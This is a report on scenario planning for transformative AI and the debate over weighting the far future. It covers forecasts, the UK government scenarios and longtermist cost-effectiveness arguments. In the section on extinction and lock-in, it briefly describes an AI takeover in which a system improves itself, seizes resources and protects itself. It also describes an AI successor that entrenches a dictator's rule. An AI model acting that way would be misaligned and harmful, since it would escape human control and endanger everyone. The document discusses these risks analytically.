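# Long-Term Scenario Planning for Transformative AI, and the Dispute over Far-Future Timescales in AI Policy and Ethics

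## Scenarios, forecasts and the two meanings of "long term"

Long-term scenario planning for transformative AI means preparing for artificial intelligence (AI) that could change society as much as industrialisation did. Planners describe several possible futures and check present policies against each. The governments, research institutes and philosophers involved disagree about how far ahead to look and how much weight to give very distant outcomes. They disagree partly about facts, such as whether anyone can forecast AI progress over decades, and partly about morals. A fair amount of the disagreement also comes from vocabulary, because they use "transformative", "forecast" and above all "long term" in more than one sense.

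### Transformative AI and AGI

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky, who described it in 2016 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy as future AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because the definition concerns only effects, it can include systems that don't resemble a human mind, but it excludes even a brilliant system if nobody uses it.

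Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared this definition with three later ones and found all four somewhat ambiguous. One of them refers to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without specifying how much change is radical. Their own definition requires the change to be practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources. They sort such changes by breadth and size. AI is narrowly transformative if it permanently alters one domain, as nuclear weapons altered warfare. It is transformative if it alters most important aspects of life, as electricity did. It is radically transformative if its effects are large enough to shift the basic measures of human progress, which they think only the agricultural and industrial revolutions have done. Karnofsky's definition, which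 this report uses from here on, corresponds to the highest level.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's condition of irreversibility excludes racial and gender bias in AI systems. In a footnote, they argue that such bias is reversible to a significant degree because humanity has made much progress against it, and they add that they are not ignoring the problem. Still, including AI surveillance but not AI discrimination is a judgment about which harms deserve long-range attention. Someone who loses a job because of a biased system may never get it back, even if bias declines across society.

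Unlike transformative AI, which is defined by its impact, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its abilities. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the American policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use AGI to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. They also list rival definitions. One requires a system to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another requires it to match a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, a test on which the 2025 model GPT-5 scored 57 percent. A third requires that AI be able to automate nearly all AI research.

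A single survey shows how much the choice matters. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would reach certain milestones. For "high-level machine intelligence" the median answer gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. For "full automation of labor" the median was 2116, which is 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues offer two explanations. Full automation, as they read it, requires economic deployment as well as capability, and answers to such surveys also swing with the wording of the question. These explanations have different implications. If the first is right, the gap carries information about how slowly economies absorb new technology. If the second is right, the gap is partly an artefact and neither date deserves much trust. The RAND study is itself unsteady here: its summary describes high-level machine intelligence as machines outperforming humans at every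 task, while a later chapter describes it as carrying out most professions about as well as a typical human, a much lower bar. (Language models drafted most of the study's text, and the human researchers checked and revised it.)

An earlier expert survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), found a similar pattern with five scenarios of increasing severity. The experts gave the earliest and least uncertain dates for the narrower forms of transformative AI.

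Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events that a forecast date could refer to: the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it; its spread into widely used products; and its measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could therefore both be right. Nobody knows how long the gaps between these events will be for AI. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

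### Forecasts, scenarios and plans

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a probability or a date attached, such as "a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047." Forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability are called timelines. Anyone can later check a forecast against events if its terms are clear enough.

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, and it need not be likely. *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), a study that used scenario writing to explore the effects of generative AI on news, describes the method as aiming for plausibility and explicitly not prediction. The UK Government Office for Science likewise declines to estimate how likely any of the five scenarios in its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is. In one of them, geopolitical conflict reduces the supply of computing power, AI progress slows after 2028, and Chinese systems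 become the default outside the United States and Europe. The scenario is meant to help government departments consider what they would do if this happened.

A plan is what somebody intends to do. The Government Office for Science deliberately leaves plans out of its scenarios, which assume no intervention by the UK government, so that policy teams can test their own measures in each one. A plan can include triggers, which are events agreed in advance as signals to change course. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who assume slow progress should reconsider once AI systems can complete multi-week software projects on their own.

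In practice, scenarios and forecasts overlap. *Imagining Our AI Future to Inform Today's Policy Discussions* (Lee, 2025) describes a workshop built around the "futures cone", a diagram that fans out from the present into possible, plausible, probable and preferable futures. Calling a future probable is already a rough forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 looks like", written in 2021, follows a single storyline about advanced AI in detail, and the think tank CFG distinguishes it from scenario collections with several branches. Readers who have only one storyline can easily take it as a prediction. Forecasts can also be used as scenarios. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to treat AGI forecasts much as defence planners treat a possible war, as something to prepare for without first agreeing on its probability.

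The usual reason for giving up probabilities is that deep uncertainty differs from risk. An insurer with records of a million drivers faces risk, because it cannot tell who will crash but knows roughly how many will. Under deep uncertainty, the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the model or the list of outcomes. The Government Office for Science considers the future of AI deeply uncertain and holds that neither more data nor more calculation can resolve such uncertainty.

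Forecasters do not fully accept that strong claim. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) argue in *Forecasting AI Progress* that reducing uncertainty about AI timelines has tremendous value, and that some of the relevant trends, such as those in computer hardware, have been regular for a long time. They also concede that most earlier attempts to forecast AI were not very effective. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and danger, which is some evidence for the sceptics. More data might still lead them to agree, but so far it has not.

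### From nuclear strategy to AI

Scenario planning grew out of Cold War strategy. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, an analyst at RAND, wrote accounts of how a nuclear war might begin and what might follow. He had no record of such wars to calculate from, so he worked through imagined sequences of events. Pierre Wack helped bring the method into business. In the early 1970s, his group at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell presented managers with futures in which oil-producing countries held back supply and the price jumped, shortly before the 1973 embargo caused such a jump. *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on scenario planning, still cites Wack's later article "Scenarios: Uncharted waters ahead", and Shell published a new set of energy scenarios in 2025.

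RAND also developed the Delphi technique, a forecasting method in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of the group's answers and then respond again. Both camps that now disagree about AI therefore got tools from RAND.

AI forecasting began decades before scenario planning for advanced AI. The computer scientist Donald Michie published a survey on the future of machine intelligence in 1973, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues count twelve major surveys between 2006 and 2020. Proposals to apply scenario planning to advanced AI date from around 2019. In a text they later revised, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reviewed explorations of AI futures by Ray Kurzweil, Nick Bostrom, Max Tegmark and others, and judged that few had used rigorous methods from futures studies. They recommended scenario planning and Delphi, possibly in combination. They were arguing for these methods and did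 not base their judgement on a systematic count, but the books they name are single-author works of argument and speculation, which gives it some support.

Governments took up the idea soon afterwards. The Government Office for Science built its first AI scenarios in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts and published them in 2025. It replaced them in June 2026 because the technology and the geopolitics had changed so much. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has produced four scenarios in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*.

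### The policy horizon and the far future

Both of these official sets of scenarios end in 2030, and each adds a short outlook to 2040 with a warning that outcomes become significantly more uncertain over that period. In the foreword to the British set, the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, writes that she hopes the scenarios will bring coherence to "long-term planning" across government, though they describe a world less than four years after publication. Other exercises look further ahead. Lee gives 5 to 50 years as the usual span for the futures cone. All of these are policy horizons, the years or decades ahead that a plan or a law should cover.

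Philosophers who write about the long term usually mean a much longer period. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, remark that a pundit who takes a "long-term" view talks about the next five or ten years. Their own "far future" begins roughly 100 years after a decision and has no end date. It includes every later generation that might ever live, and they try to estimate how many people there could be.

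For their most cautious figure, they assume that humanity never settles space or creates conscious machines, and that it lasts another million years, a span based on the lifetimes of other mammal species. At ten billion (10¹⁰) lives per century, those 10⁴ centuries would contain 10¹⁴ lives, or a hundred trillion. Their main estimate, which gives some weight to space settlement and digital minds, is 10²⁴, ten billion times as many.

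On this timescale, everything in the British scenarios belongs to the near future, including the notes on 2040, and so does the survey date of 2116 for the full automation of labour. The publisher's description of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), an academic collection, puts the boundary in about the same place. It contrasts familiar calls for a long view of climate change or poverty, which concern decades or perhaps a century, with longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, which concerns a much longer period.

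A policy horizon is the period somebody plans for, while the far future matters when somebody asks whose interests count. A person can therefore write a five-year plan for the sake of people who will live a million years from now, reasoning that a catastrophe in the next five years would mean those people never exist. Greaves and MacAskill argue similarly when they recommend present spending on AI safety. The Government Office for Science looks only as far as 2030, but warns that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms" if governments do not intervene. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential, so even a document with a very short horizon can concern humanity's whole future. An official can also plan pensions for 2060 without any opinion about the year 3000.

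### Five positions and three questions

The debate over AI policy contains five main positions.

- The far future should guide AI policy, because so many people may live in it and because decisions about AI may affect them all.
- Governments should plan across several scenarios and prefer robust policies, which do acceptably well in many futures though they may be the best in none.
- Better forecasts can narrow the uncertainty, and policy should make use of them.
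- Present harms, such as discrimination, deception, surveillance and job loss, should come first, because AI systems already inflict them on people who are alive now.
- The division of AI concerns into near-term and long-term is a mistake, because the same systems and the same institutions often lie behind both.

A person can hold more than one of these positions. Sarma and colleagues want planners to combine forecasts with scenarios, and a longtermist may find either method useful. The positions conflict mainly when their supporters compete for the same research money, public attention or legislative time.

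The dispute is partly moral, and no amount of evidence will establish how much a life in the distant future should count today. But it also involves three questions of fact. The first is how reliable long-range forecasts are. If forecasts of AI more than a few years out do little better than guesswork, the case for relying on them is weak, and longtermists, too, have to work with very rough probabilities. The second is whether scenario exercises improve decisions. Officials may enjoy a workshop and come away with new ideas, but still make the same decisions they would have made without it. The third is whether discussing distant risks takes attention, money or legislative effort away from addressing present harms. If it does not, those who put present harms first lose one of their main complaints against longtermism, though they keep their moral argument.

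## The argument that the far future should guide AI policy

Longtermists hold that future people count morally as much as people alive today. They add that there may be an enormous number of future people, and that some present choices will affect them long after everyone now living has died. They conclude that governments should judge AI policy largely by its effects on the far future. Apart from the charge that longtermism serves the powerful, most objections concern whether the lasting effects of present choices are as large as longtermists think and whether anyone can foresee them.

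### From future lives to present spending

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying space settlement. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars and that ten billion people could live around each. There would then be room for 10²³ people, so humanity loses more than 10¹³ potential lives with every second of delay. With simulated minds in place of biological humans, the loss rises to about 10²⁹ lives per second.

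Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly, even though this argument seems to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people can realistically hasten or delay space settlement by only years or decades. A delay of 10 million years would lose only 1 percent of a billion years. He therefore estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. The same reasoning favours a long delay in developing advanced AI if the delay would make it even slightly safer.

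Greaves and MacAskill defend a more exact thesis, strong longtermism. It holds that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and brings much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future. "Benefits" here roughly means expected benefits, with the value of each possible result weighted by its probability, given what people know when they decide.

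To test the thesis, Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets as the benchmark. Bednets prevent malaria and save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. An intervention can beat them through its far-future benefits only if its effects last, and most effects fade. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for "persistent states", conditions that the world, once in them, would probably stay in for an extremely long time. Extinction is the clearest example. If the world could soon settle into either of two persistent states, one much better than the other, even a small increase in the probability of the better one would have a very large expected value.

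They apply this to three kinds of spending. The table gives their estimates of lives saved, or the equivalent, per $100. The columns use the main estimate of the number of future lives, a lower estimate, and the most cautious estimate, which excludes space settlement and digital minds.

| Spending | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
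| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

Only the spending on AI beats bednets in every column, but it also has the weakest evidence behind it. The asteroid estimate draws on a survey of the sky with a known cost and success rate, whereas Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists for AI. They note that experts tend to put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1 to 10 percent. To be cautious, they assume 0.1 percent over the coming century, and they guess that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1 percent of such catastrophes. On these assumptions, $1 billion lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000.

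The guess about cost also dates from 2021, when they described work on AI safety as extremely neglected. They call this neglect crucial to their argument and aren't sure strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term measures. As spending on AI safety grows, the next billion dollars should achieve less.

### Extinction and lock-in

Proponents favour AI as an example partly because it could lead to more than one persistent state. The familiar fear is a takeover, in which a system about as capable as a human improves its own design, becomes far more capable than people in virtually every domain, and seizes resources to pursue its aims and protect itself. It might then eliminate humanity or permanently suppress it.

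The other danger is lock-in, in which a set of values or a group of rulers becomes so secure that later generations can't change it. Greaves and MacAskill describe how an authoritarian country might bring this about. In their scenario, the country builds superintelligent AI well before its rivals and uses it to dominate the world. AI police prevent rebellions and an AI army makes a coup impossible. Before he dies, the leader passes power to an AI system that shares his goals, perhaps because programmers wrote them in or because it learned them from his speech and behaviour. This successor wouldn't age, and it could copy itself as easily as people copy software today.

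Longtermists can also use lock-in to answer philosophers who hold a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. On this view, early extinction harms the people who die but not those who are never born, so most of the astronomical loss doesn't count. Under lock-in, a large population exists either way, and the choice affects how well those people live. Greaves and MacAskill add that there would be a case for preventing lock-in even if the future were likely to be bad on balance, whereas preventing extinction might then do no good.

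This reply doesn't work against every person-affecting view. AI policy would change which people meet and have children, so the better and worse futures would contain different people. On the narrowest version of the view, nobody can compare the two futures. Greaves and MacAskill reject that version as implausible, and point out that it would also undercut most of the duty to limit climate change, since climate policy also affects who is born.

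It is harder to judge how long a locked-in regime would last. Human tyrannies end through death, disputed successions, revolts and defeat, and the scenario removes these causes. This is a reason to expect an AI-run regime to outlast any earlier one, but it is weak evidence that the regime would last a million years. Its goals might drift as it copied and improved itself, or it might split into rival systems. Extinction is permanent in a way that no government has been, so estimates of how long lock-in would last should have wider error margins.

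### Thorstad's calculation

Thorstad (2023) argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high existential risk usually weakens the case for acting to reduce it, because a vast future has little bearing on present decisions if humanity probably won't survive to enjoy it. He directs this objection at people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value, as many longtermists do. Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and the median estimate at a 2008 conference in Oxford was a 19 percent chance of human extinction by then.

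His simplest model treats every existential catastrophe as extinction and assumes that an action affects only the risk in the present century. Let *v* be the value of one century of human life, *r* the risk of extinction per century, and *f* the fraction by which the action cuts this century's risk. If *r* stays constant for ever, surviving the present century is worth *v*/*r* in expectation, counting this century and all later ones. At a risk of 20 percent that is 5*v*, and at 0.1 percent it is 1,000*v*. The action raises the chance of survival by *f*·*r*, so its expected gain is

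*f*·*r* × *v*/*r* = *f*·*v*

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1*v*, or a tenth of the value of one century, whether the risk is 20 percent or 2 percent. When *r* is higher, the same proportional cut adds more to the chance of survival, but the future it saves is shorter by the same factor, so the two effects cancel.

Now suppose the risk falls to a much lower level, *q*, from the next century onwards. Surviving this century is then worth *v*/*q*, and the gain becomes

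*f*·*r* × *v*/*q* = *f*·*r*·*v*/*q*

With *r* at 20 percent, *q* at 0.01 percent and *f* at 10 percent, the gain is 200*v*, two thousand times as much as before. The whole difference comes from the assumption that the danger is about to pass. Thorstad calls this assumption the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan.

The danger must also pass soon. The next table shows the gain from the same 10 percent cut if the 20 percent risk lasts for various numbers of centuries before it falls. The column for a single century applies Thorstad's formula, and the rest are his own results. (His text links the figure of 160*v* to a later risk of 0.1 percent, but his formula and table give 0.01 percent.)

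| Later risk per century | 1 century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20 percent chance of death each day for a weekend with one who faces the same chance each day for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die within the year whatever happens today, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

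He also tries other ways to reconcile high risk with astronomical value. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, the 10 percent cut is worth 0.5*v* at a constant risk of 20 percent. If value grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5*v*, and with the cube, 60.5*v*. Without such growth, an action that somehow reduced the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of *v*. Cubic growth makes a real difference, but would require something like steady expansion through space in all directions, beginning soon.

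Under Thorstad's model, Greaves and MacAskill's cost estimate depends heavily on the risk humanity faces in each century. Their most cautious population figure assumes that humanity lasts 10,000 centuries, which corresponds to an average risk of about 0.01 percent per century. If the risk were instead a constant 20 percent, with ten billion lives in each century, the AI spending they consider would save about 0.05 lives per $100, only twice as many as bednets, rather than 100.

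The result changes again for someone pessimistic about AI in particular. Suppose AI accounts for half of the 20 percent risk, and $1 billion still prevents 1 percent of AI catastrophes. Each $100 then saves about 5 lives, two hundred times as many as bednets would, even though the risk never falls. Thorstad's objection removes the astronomical figures, but a tenth or even a thousandth of all human life in a century is still a great deal. He accepts that work on existential risk could be quite valuable at current levels of spending.

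In a follow-up, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) argues that common errors inflate the value of reducing such risks. One is to confuse the risk in a single century with the cumulative risk over all time. Bostrom's cut of one percentage point is enormously valuable only if it raises humanity's chance of surviving in the very long run. At a constant 20 percent risk per century, the chance of surviving even 100 centuries is about one in five billion, so no action confined to this century could raise it by one percentage point.

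### Will the danger pass?

Some writers expect the danger to pass because humanity will become wiser. Sagan thought that technological power had grown faster than the wisdom to use it, and Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity, as people do when they grow up. Thorstad thinks these hopes are too vague to support a hundredfold or greater drop in risk. Unity, for instance, would lead governments to care about everyone's safety, not only their own citizens'. But India and China each have more than 15 percent of the world's population, so unification would multiply the number of people their governments care about by less than seven.

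A more rigorous argument comes from economics. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 growth model divides an economy between consumption, which raises existential risk, and safety, which lowers it. As people become richer, each extra purchase adds less to their welfare, while they have more to lose from a catastrophe. A society that allocates its resources optimally therefore moves workers and research into safety. The risk may rise at first, but under a range of conditions it eventually falls towards zero.

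Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he has two serious doubts. First, the risks that worry pessimists most, from engineered pandemics and AI, come more from new technology than from consumption. Second, real societies don't allocate resources optimally. Each country would rather let others pay for global safety, and politicians who face elections every few years have little reason to fund it.

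Others hope that settling other planets will protect humanity, since a disaster on one might spare the rest. This would protect people well against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only one in ten thousand over the next century. Settlers on Mars would have far less protection from a hostile superintelligence. Colonies around distant stars might be safer because nothing can cross the distance quickly, but humanity won't have them for many millennia, which is far too late to end the period of danger as soon as the argument requires.

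AI itself might end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority that can manage every other risk. Bostrom has discussed this possibility, but Thorstad leaves it aside as too complex for his paper. This gap matters most for AI policy, because if a superintelligent system could keep civilisation stable for millions of years, the coming decades might decide between a very long future and none. Such a system would also have all the powers that make lock-in possible, so the more plausible permanent safety becomes, the more it matters who controls the system and what goals it has.

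Several critics of Thorstad reply that longtermists don't have to show that the danger will probably pass, because a small probability that it will is enough for anyone who maximises expected value. If there is a 1 percent chance that the risk will fall as in the 200*v* example, that possibility alone contributes 2*v*, twenty times the gain under constant risk. Thorstad answers that people should support such probabilities with evidence. The critics' arithmetic is right, but if the probability were 0.001 percent, the contribution would be only 0.002*v*, and nobody has shown which figure is nearer the truth.

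### Effects that later events cancel

Humanity might survive for a very long time without present actions contributing much to its survival. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks how much the difficulty of predictably affecting the distant future reduces the value of trying. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, he compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poorer countries would produce 10,000 extra quality-adjusted life years, each equivalent to a year in full health. Research on preventing pandemics might avert an existential catastrophe and so make a lasting difference.

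Tarsney's model includes what he calls exogenous nullifying events, later events that cancel the difference an earlier intervention made. If research prevents extinction in this century but an unrelated disaster kills everyone 300 years later, the benefit stops there. Likewise, if humanity dies out but another intelligent species eventually builds a comparable civilisation, extinction will have done less harm than it seemed to. The model multiplies the value of civilisation at each future date by the probability that no such event has yet occurred, and adds up the results over time.

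Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI illustrates the method. At their rate, spending $1 million lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 100 million. If ten billion people live in good health, this adds 100 expected life years for every year the effect lasts, so the effect must last 100 years to match the public health programmes. If the chance that something cancels the effect is 1 percent a year, it lasts 100 years on average. The spending on AI therefore does better than the public health programmes only if the annual chance of cancellation is below 1 percent.

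The case for prioritising the long term is stronger if civilisation keeps growing. Tarsney considers a civilisation that spreads through space at a fixed speed in all directions, so the volume it settles grows with the cube of time. Distant centuries can then matter a great deal even if a present action probably has no effect on them.

He concludes that longtermism does well if one maximises expected value and is willing to rely on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. But on some plausible views about the world, it does better than helping people in the near term only because of those tiny probabilities. This is weaker support than the table of lives per $100 suggests, but it is far from a refutation.

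### Cluelessness

Tarsney assumes that planners know whether the remote effects of their actions will be good or bad. The problem of cluelessness is that they may not. Even a trip to the shops can slightly alter when people meet and have children, and so change who is alive in a thousand years. Greaves and MacAskill think this form of the problem is harmless because nobody has any reason to expect the accidental effects of one trip to be better than those of another, so they cancel out in expectation. Research on AI safety is different because it has an intended effect, and they consider it too pessimistic to insist that it is as likely to backfire as to succeed.

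People may also overlook whole categories of consequence. Greaves and MacAskill imagine medieval longtermists who knew nothing of the coming scientific revolution and concluded that they could best help the future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force. Modern planners may be making mistakes as large, and most attempts to foresee the distant future have gone badly. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a decision-maker can include a category for "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of" and still act reasonably on present knowledge.

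That reply is adequate if unknown considerations are as likely to favour a policy as to count against it. Some critics think a single overlooked factor could easily turn a benefit into a harm. For example, Ord and others oppose research into deflecting asteroids because people could also use the technology to steer one towards Earth. AI safety research could also do harm if it made dangerous systems more useful and so encouraged companies to deploy them sooner. These examples show that planners should look for ways a measure could backfire. They don't show that every measure is equally likely to do harm, and a planner who believed that would have no reason to prefer one policy to another for its long-run effects.

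Another objection is that the probabilities are arbitrary. Greaves and MacAskill respond by working out what a sceptic would have to believe. If the future holds only 10¹⁴ lives, AI has a 0.001 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and $1 billion removes only 0.001 percent of that risk, the spending would save 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than bednets save. Greaves and MacAskill call this combination of beliefs unreasonable, though they admit the point is contentious. The extremely low risk is hard to defend given what surveyed AI researchers believe, but the tiny effect of spending is easier to defend because nobody has measured how much $1 billion reduces the risk.

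### Tiny probabilities

Suppose you can either save a thousand lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always recommends such gambles when the prize is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

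Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have studied the cost of avoiding fanaticism. Their argument uses a long series of gambles that starts with a certain benefit. Each later gamble has a slightly lower chance of winning than the last and a much larger prize. If each step is an improvement, the final long shot must be better than the certain benefit. To avoid this fanatical conclusion, a theory must imply that at some point in the series, no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a tiny decrease in its probability. This also seems wrong, so every theory has an awkward consequence.

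Governments may be able to avoid the charge of fanaticism altogether. People wear helmets to guard against a one-in-a-million chance of death, roughly the risk of cycling 35 miles, and nobody considers this fanatical. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that a government spending $1 billion on AI safety has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, ten times the cyclist's chance of death. A donor who gives $10,000 has a proportional chance of one in ten billion. The charge is therefore much stronger against private donations than against public policy.

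The comparison with helmets covers only the chance that the spending works, but the number of lives at stake also depends on small probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that a 0.01 percent credence that humanity fills the Milky Way adds at least 10³² expected lives, so the most extravagant scenario dominates the total. A policymaker who distrusts such figures can use their cautious estimate of 10¹⁴ lives, which still assumes that an Earth-bound civilisation survives for a million years. Only AI, among their three examples, does better than bednets on that estimate.

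### Discounting

Economists often give future benefits less weight than present ones, partly because a future benefit may never arrive and because future people, if they are richer than we are, will gain less from an extra dollar. The dispute over longtermism is instead about pure time preference, giving a person's welfare less weight merely because it occurs later.

Even a low discount rate has large effects. At 1 percent a year, with a constant population, the whole future counts for as much as 100 undiscounted years. If humanity lasts a million years, as in Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate, their figure for AI spending falls from 100 lives per $100 to about 0.01, less than half the figure for bednets. At 0.1 percent a year it falls to about 0.1, still more than bednets. The rate therefore determines who is right between Greaves and MacAskill, who say that even a modest rate would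 defeat their argument, and Bostrom, who thinks his conclusion could survive some discounting.

The usual reply is that suffering matters just as much whenever it occurs. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, starts from this principle. Most moral philosophers agree, but economists are more divided. In one survey of economists who study discounting, 38 percent supported a zero rate of pure time preference.

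A better argument for discounting appeals to relationships. Most people think parents may favour their own children over strangers. Perhaps a generation may likewise favour its contemporaries and near descendants over people thousands of years away, an idea the philosopher Andreas Mogensen calls discounting for kinship. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that such partiality could justify a discount steep enough to defeat their argument. They may be right if the expected gains are astronomical. If Thorstad is right that the gains are much smaller, a moderate preference for people alive now could change the decision.

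Thorstad's work also suggests that critics may not need pure time preference to discount the far future. If humanity faces a 20 percent risk of extinction per century, the expected value of future benefits falls by about 0.2 percent a year because there may be nobody left to enjoy them. Someone who gives every generation equal weight should still discount at that rate for as long as the risk lasts.

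### How much depends on the far future

In 2015 Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, asked in the journal *Futures* how much of the action against catastrophes depends on the far-future argument. Concern for people alive today, or some other motive, may be enough. If it is, governments can agree on many measures without settling the disputes about far-future generations.

The figures for AI suggest that benefits to people alive today can justify a good deal of spending on reducing the risk. A catastrophe that killed everyone alive today would kill about eight billion people. If spending $1 billion lowers its probability by one in 100,000, that saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. This is about three times the cost of saving a life with bednets, but rich countries routinely pay far more than $12,500 to save a life through road safety or medical care. If the risk from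 AI is 1 percent instead of Greaves and MacAskill's deliberately low 0.1 percent, the cost falls to $1,250. These estimates are somewhat favorable to the spending, since many of today's people would already have died before a catastrophe late in the century, and they rely on the same guess about what $1 billion can achieve. Still, Thorstad also accepts that some work on existential risk may be worth its cost for the sake of people alive today.

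People can support the same measures for other reasons. Stronger health systems reduce the risk of an extinction-level pandemic and also treat ordinary illnesses, and a health minister can defend them for that second reason alone.

The far-future argument matters more to how much governments should give up for safety. Bostrom considered the case where only existing people count. He assumed that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them, a disaster he placed in the same broad class as world poverty and disease. Preventing it would be very important but wouldn't automatically outrank everything else. He added that some people alive today might get to enjoy extremely long lives and the resources of space, if the technology arrives in time. Acting for their sake would mean weighing the danger of moving too fast against the certainty that many of them will die of old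 age during a delay.

Measures whose benefits would arrive only after several generations, such as a public fund reserved for later opportunities to protect the far future, offer little to people alive now. So do very long delays to AI. A voter who cares only about living people could support a pause of a few years while researchers tested a dangerous system, but would have no reason to support a pause of two centuries. Under Bostrom's original argument, the longer pause would be the right choice if it made humanity's survival even slightly more likely.

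## The argument for planning across scenarios instead of predicting

Greaves and MacAskill's case for spending on AI safety depends on figures that nobody has measured, such as how much $1 billion would reduce the risk. Scenario planners want governments to depend less on such figures. They argue that when people cannot agree how likely different futures are, a government should choose a robust policy, one that works reasonably well in many of those futures, over one that is best only in the future it expects.

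A plan fitted to a single forecast can fail badly if the forecast is wrong. A government that expects AI progress to stall will be unprepared if companies start replacing office workers in large numbers, while one that expects superintelligence within three years may needlessly cripple a useful industry. Waiting for experts to agree doesn't solve the problem, because AI companies will keep working in the meantime. Scenario planners argue that people can often choose sensibly without first agreeing on how likely each future is, though they don't claim that all futures are equally likely. Choosing this way requires a set of scenarios wide enough to include the futures that matter, and a way to compare policies across them.

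### The British scenarios

The Government Office for Science built its first set of scenarios in 2023. Its staff and the experts they consulted began by looking for critical uncertainties, factors that are very important to the outcome and very uncertain. They chose five: how capable AI would become, who would own it and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how far countries would cooperate. For each, they described two extreme but plausible outcomes in 2030, which gives 32 (2⁵) combinations.

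Thirty-two futures are too many for officials to work with, and some of them make no sense. To narrow them down, the team used morphological analysis, a method the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s. Analysts take the outcomes two at a time and ask whether both could happen in the same world. They might decide, for example, that very unreliable AI systems couldn't be running most of the economy. They then discard every combination that contains an impossible pair. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each produce 40 pairs to check, and rejecting a single pair removes eight of the 32 combinations. The British team's checks left 13 combinations, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

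The experts voted for variety rather than likelihood, so counting scenarios doesn't give probabilities. Two of the five current scenarios involve slower progress, but that doesn't mean slower progress has a 40 percent chance.

For the June 2026 revision, the office separated the effect of AI on jobs from the spread of AI, which brought the number of uncertainties to six. It scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5, wrote five new narratives, and grouped the narratives into three trajectories for AI capability.

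| Trajectory by 2030 | Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn | Organisations use AI cautiously, job losses fall mainly on junior and routine roles, and defences contain most harms |
| | Open Frontier | Many companies and countries compete, cheap models spread widely, and attackers outpace defenders |
| AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth | People stay involved in most tasks, many new jobs appear, and allies share safety standards |
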